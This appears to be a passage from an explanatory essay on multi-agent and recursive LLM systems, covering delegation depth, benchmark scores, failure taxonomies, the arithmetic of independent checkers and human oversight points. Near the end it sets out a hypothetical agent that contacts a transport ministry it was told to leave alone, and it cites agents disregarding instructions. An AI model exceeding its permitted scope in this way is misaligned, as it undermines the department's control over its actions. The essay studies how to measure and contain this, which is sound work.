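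*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related method in terms of a stack like the one for the Tower of Hanoi. The model reads only the record on top, and a finished call passes its answer to the record below. The depth-1 system in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) delegates without a second model, because the same model answers at both levels.

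A depth limit alone does not keep the work small. If every call makes ten more calls and the maximum depth is 3, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls, and a program can make ten thousand calls as easily as ten. Nothing guarantees that the model will set Final, but its working text eventually fills up, which limits the number of turns. If it has room for 272,000 tokens, as GPT-5 does, and each turn adds 2,000, it gets at most 136 turns. Zhang and colleagues note that this limit could be removed, but that developers would usually want to cap the number of turns anyway. They leave runaway costs for later work.

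They tested the method on GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls, and on Qwen3-Coder, an open model. In a test called OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
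|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

More levels helped GPT-5 a great deal on pairs but hardly at all on single entries. OOLONG has only 50 questions, so scores of 56 and 58 differ by one question. Qwen3-Coder did worse on both tests at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1. It often made errors in the programs it wrote, and the models it called made the same kind of error when they also wrote programs.

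In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of this work with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In a simple search of a long text for one phrase, DeepSeek found the phrase every time without the method, but only 85 per cent of the time at depth 1 and 70 per cent at depth 2. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. On one OOLONG question at depth 2, the model spent more than twelve minutes writing out its steps and starting new calls to recheck answers it already had. Wang attributes this to the lack of a stopping mechanism.

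This is the closest these experiments come to the regress about deciding how long to think, although the run did end. The evidence is weak because Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions. DeepSeek's drop on OOLONG from 42.1 at depth 1 to 33.7 at depth 2 is equivalent to less than two questions. DeepSeek's score of zero without the method is also misleading, because the model had found answers but had not put them in the required format.

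### When delegation helps

If every subproblem needed another system to manage it, an agent working alone should make no progress. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and repairing software. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system merely joined their answers. In the second, a central agent assigned the work and reviewed it. In the third, the agents talked to one another, and the fourth combined a central agent with some discussion among the agents. The researchers allowed teams and single agents the same total number of steps.

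The results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's official filings while another followed the news, single agents succeeded in 34.9 per cent of tasks and centrally managed teams in 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. In planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time, centrally managed teams 28.2 per cent and teams of separate agents 17 per cent. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

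One of the planning tasks was to craft a wall out of six blocks of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centrally managed team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe took no time and all the agents could see the inventory, so only the third had anything useful to do. The team had split the task into a finite number of easy parts, but it split the task badly and used up steps that it needed for the work.

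Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. Their formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the cases not used to fit it, but it explained only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, so the 45 per cent threshold is a rough guide. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern holds for better models, they will have less need to delegate tasks of this size.

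Anthropic reports a much larger benefit from teams. Its research system, in which Claude Opus 4 leads Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, did 90.2 per cent better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's own test. But systems like this use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On a public test of web research, Anthropic found that token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using more tokens, and comparisons with a fixed budget remove that advantage.

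*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding agents helps up to a certain number and then does harm. In the system it studied, token use grew with the square of the number of agents, so twenty agents would use about four times as many tokens as ten. A chain of managers would use too many tokens to be useful at some finite length.

There is also a theoretical argument for using one agent. Tran and Kiela, whose 2026 paper *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) discusses, start from a theorem of information theory, the *data processing inequality*. If an agent summarises a text without consulting anything else, then

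information about the answer in the summary ≤ information about the answer in the text.

Passing summaries between agents can lose information but cannot add any, so a single agent that has read everything should do at least as well as a team with the same computing budget. Tran and Kiela confirmed this for questions that require combining several facts.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* replies that the argument assumes a single agent stays equally accurate however much text it has accumulated. Suppose instead that a fresh agent makes one error in a thousand steps, that its error rate climbs towards five in a thousand as its working text fills up, and that handing over to a new agent causes an error two times in a thousand. A team that hands over after every step then makes about three errors in a thousand steps, so it beats the single agent if the task is long enough. If the single agent's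 rate climbed only to two in a thousand, it would beat that team at any length. A team that handed over less often might still do better than the single agent, because each new agent would start again at the lower error rate and there would be fewer handover errors.

In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues provided striking evidence for dividing up work when their system solved the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi without an error. The puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system handled each move separately and took several votes on it before accepting it. However, the researchers had supplied the method for choosing moves, and every move had one right answer. Nobody has a comparable method for decisions such as whether to renegotiate with a caterer.

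### Failing to stop and dividing the work badly

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into fourteen types. Six experts helped develop the list, and a language model then used it to classify failures in records of 1,642 runs. The figures below are shares of the failures the model found, not of the runs.

| Problem | Type of failure | Share |
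|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| The task and its limits | Disregarding the instructions | 11.8% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Going ahead without clearing up an ambiguity | 6.8% |
| Checking | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Approving something wrong | 9.1% |

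Going on too long accounts for 28.1 per cent of the failures, so the objector is right that stopping is difficult. But an agent that repeats a finished step is repeating work at one level, whereas the objection predicts an agent that cannot take its first step because it is waiting for an endless series of managers. The second group accounts for 26 per cent of the failures, and making an agent stop sooner would not prevent those mistakes. Most of the systems ran on models that are now old, so the proportions may have changed a good deal.

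Designers can fairly easily take the decision to stop away from the model. In the fault-diagnosis system described in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), ordinary fixed code tracks progress, decides when to stop and checks the results, while the model only reasons about causes. The paper claims that this design eliminates two groups of failures that make up over two-thirds of those Cemri and colleagues counted. That seems too optimistic, because one of the groups includes disregarding instructions, and fixed code that can end a loop after fifty rounds still cannot make a model understand what it was asked to do.

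### The arithmetic of checking

These mistakes bear on the reading of the objection that no final check is possible. Suppose a conference involves forty scope decisions, one for each job in the tree, and that the organiser gets each right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all forty are right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The organiser will make two mistakes on average, and only about one conference in eight will have none.

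Adding a checker that catches and corrects 80 per cent of the mistakes cuts the error rate for each decision from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of getting all 40 decisions right is then 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. If a second checker independently catches 80 per cent of what the first one misses, the error rate falls to 0.2 per cent. The table continues the series.

| Independent checkers | Errors left per decision | Chance that all 40 are right |
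|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 5 | 0.0016% | 99.94% |

The objector is right that no finite number of checkers brings the last column to 100 per cent, but an infinite chain would add only eight percentage points to what two checkers achieve. Raising the organiser's accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent would add 54 points without any checker. The number of checkers soon matters much less than how good the decisions and the checkers are.

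The figures in the table also depend on checkers never overruling a correct decision. If the first checker overrules 1 per cent of correct decisions, the error rate is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.95 per cent, and the chance of a perfect run is 45 per cent instead of 67. If it overrules 5 per cent of them, the chance falls to 9 per cent, which is worse than having no checker. Adding a layer of management can therefore make results worse, as it did for the Minecraft teams.

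### Why checkers make the same mistakes

The least realistic assumption is that checkers miss mistakes independently of one another. If one mistake in ten is invisible to every checker built on the same model, and each checker catches 80 per cent of mistakes overall, two such checkers give a perfect run about 80 per cent of the time instead of 92 per cent. Adding more of these checkers can never raise this above 82 per cent, because the invisible mistakes leave an error rate of 0.5 per cent.

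*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence and how strongly their right and wrong answers are correlated. The estimate implies that some teams have a hard ceiling beyond which further agents add almost nothing, while in other teams more agents keep adding evidence. A developer could use the same measure to test whether mixing different kinds of model helps.

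Two runs of one model have the same training, so they will often treat the same facts as unimportant. They may also read the same defective record. When an agent's working text grows too long, many systems replace the older parts with a summary, and *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that this can silently remove constraints on the task. If the department wrote "do not change the catering" at the start and the summary leaves it out, the organiser may renegotiate the catering contract. Adding reviewers will not catch the mistake if they all read only the summary.

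Anthropic used a language model to grade its research system's answers, partly on the quality of their sources, but human testers were the ones who noticed that the early agents consistently chose websites written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. The testers helped because their habits differed from the agents'. People also share blind spots with their colleagues, but these are less likely to coincide with a model's.

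Some review is still better than none. Kim and colleagues used the amount of text agents produced to estimate how much extra work teams did because of failures in coordination. With a single agent counted as 1, the factor was 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a central reviewer. Measured by failed tasks, however, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

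### Where checking ends in practice

Chains of checking usually end in something that does not need another AI system to interpret it. The simplest example is a fixed permission. If the conference organiser has no access to the account that sends official letters, it cannot send one to the transport ministry. No system has to judge at that point whether lobbying is part of organising a conference, because somebody settled the question beforehand, perhaps badly, and the code applies the answer every time.

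A test can also end the chain. A program can compare the date on the hall's confirmation with the date in the department's request, or add up the invoices and compare the total with the budget. Passing shows only that the work has the property the test measures, so a hall booked for the right date could still lack a wheelchair ramp.

For what is left, the chain of delegation usually ends with a person. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that autonomous systems need such points, which it calls anchors. It places them in the instructions each agent receives, at the handovers between agents, and in the standard for judging the finished work. It also argues that checking every part cannot replace checking the whole. Suppose one subagent books the guests a coach that arrives at nine, and another moves the opening talk to half past eight to suit the speaker. Each has done what it was asked,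 but the guests will miss the talk.

A person cannot examine everything that hundreds of subagents do, but most mistakes about scope are easy to undo. Suppose only five of the forty decisions lead to irreversible actions, such as cancelling a contract. If each decision is right 99 per cent of the time with one automatic checker, all five are right in 0.99⁵ ≈ 95 per cent of runs. If a person then reviews those five and independently catches 80 per cent of the remaining mistakes, the figure rises to 99 per cent. Nobody checks this person, who may be tired or not know about the colleague's allergy, but the same is true when people organise conferences for one another.

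### Measuring whether agents stay within their tasks

The figure of 95 per cent is an assumption, and the studies of failure do not provide a measured rate to replace it. Cemri and colleagues found that agents disregard instructions and drift away from their tasks, but they reported these problems as shares of failures, so their figures cannot be used to calculate how often an agent gets a scope decision right.

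A developer could measure this by running the conference organiser a hundred times in a simulated department that has told it to leave the transport ministry alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the organiser writes to the ministry in 30 runs, and an older, less capable model does so in 6. A model that finds more ways to reach its goal also has more opportunities to leave its task, which might partly explain why the more capable model did worse.

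The newer model would have left the ministry alone in 70 runs and the older one in 94, so an objector could not take such a result as proof that machines cannot judge scope. Those figures would not measure good judgement, though, because either model might have done so in some runs only because it never thought of writing. The bad runs would also not show whether the model misunderstood its limits or knowingly exceeded them. A second reviewer might help with a misunderstanding, but if the model knows the limit and ignores it, the department would do better to withhold the permission.
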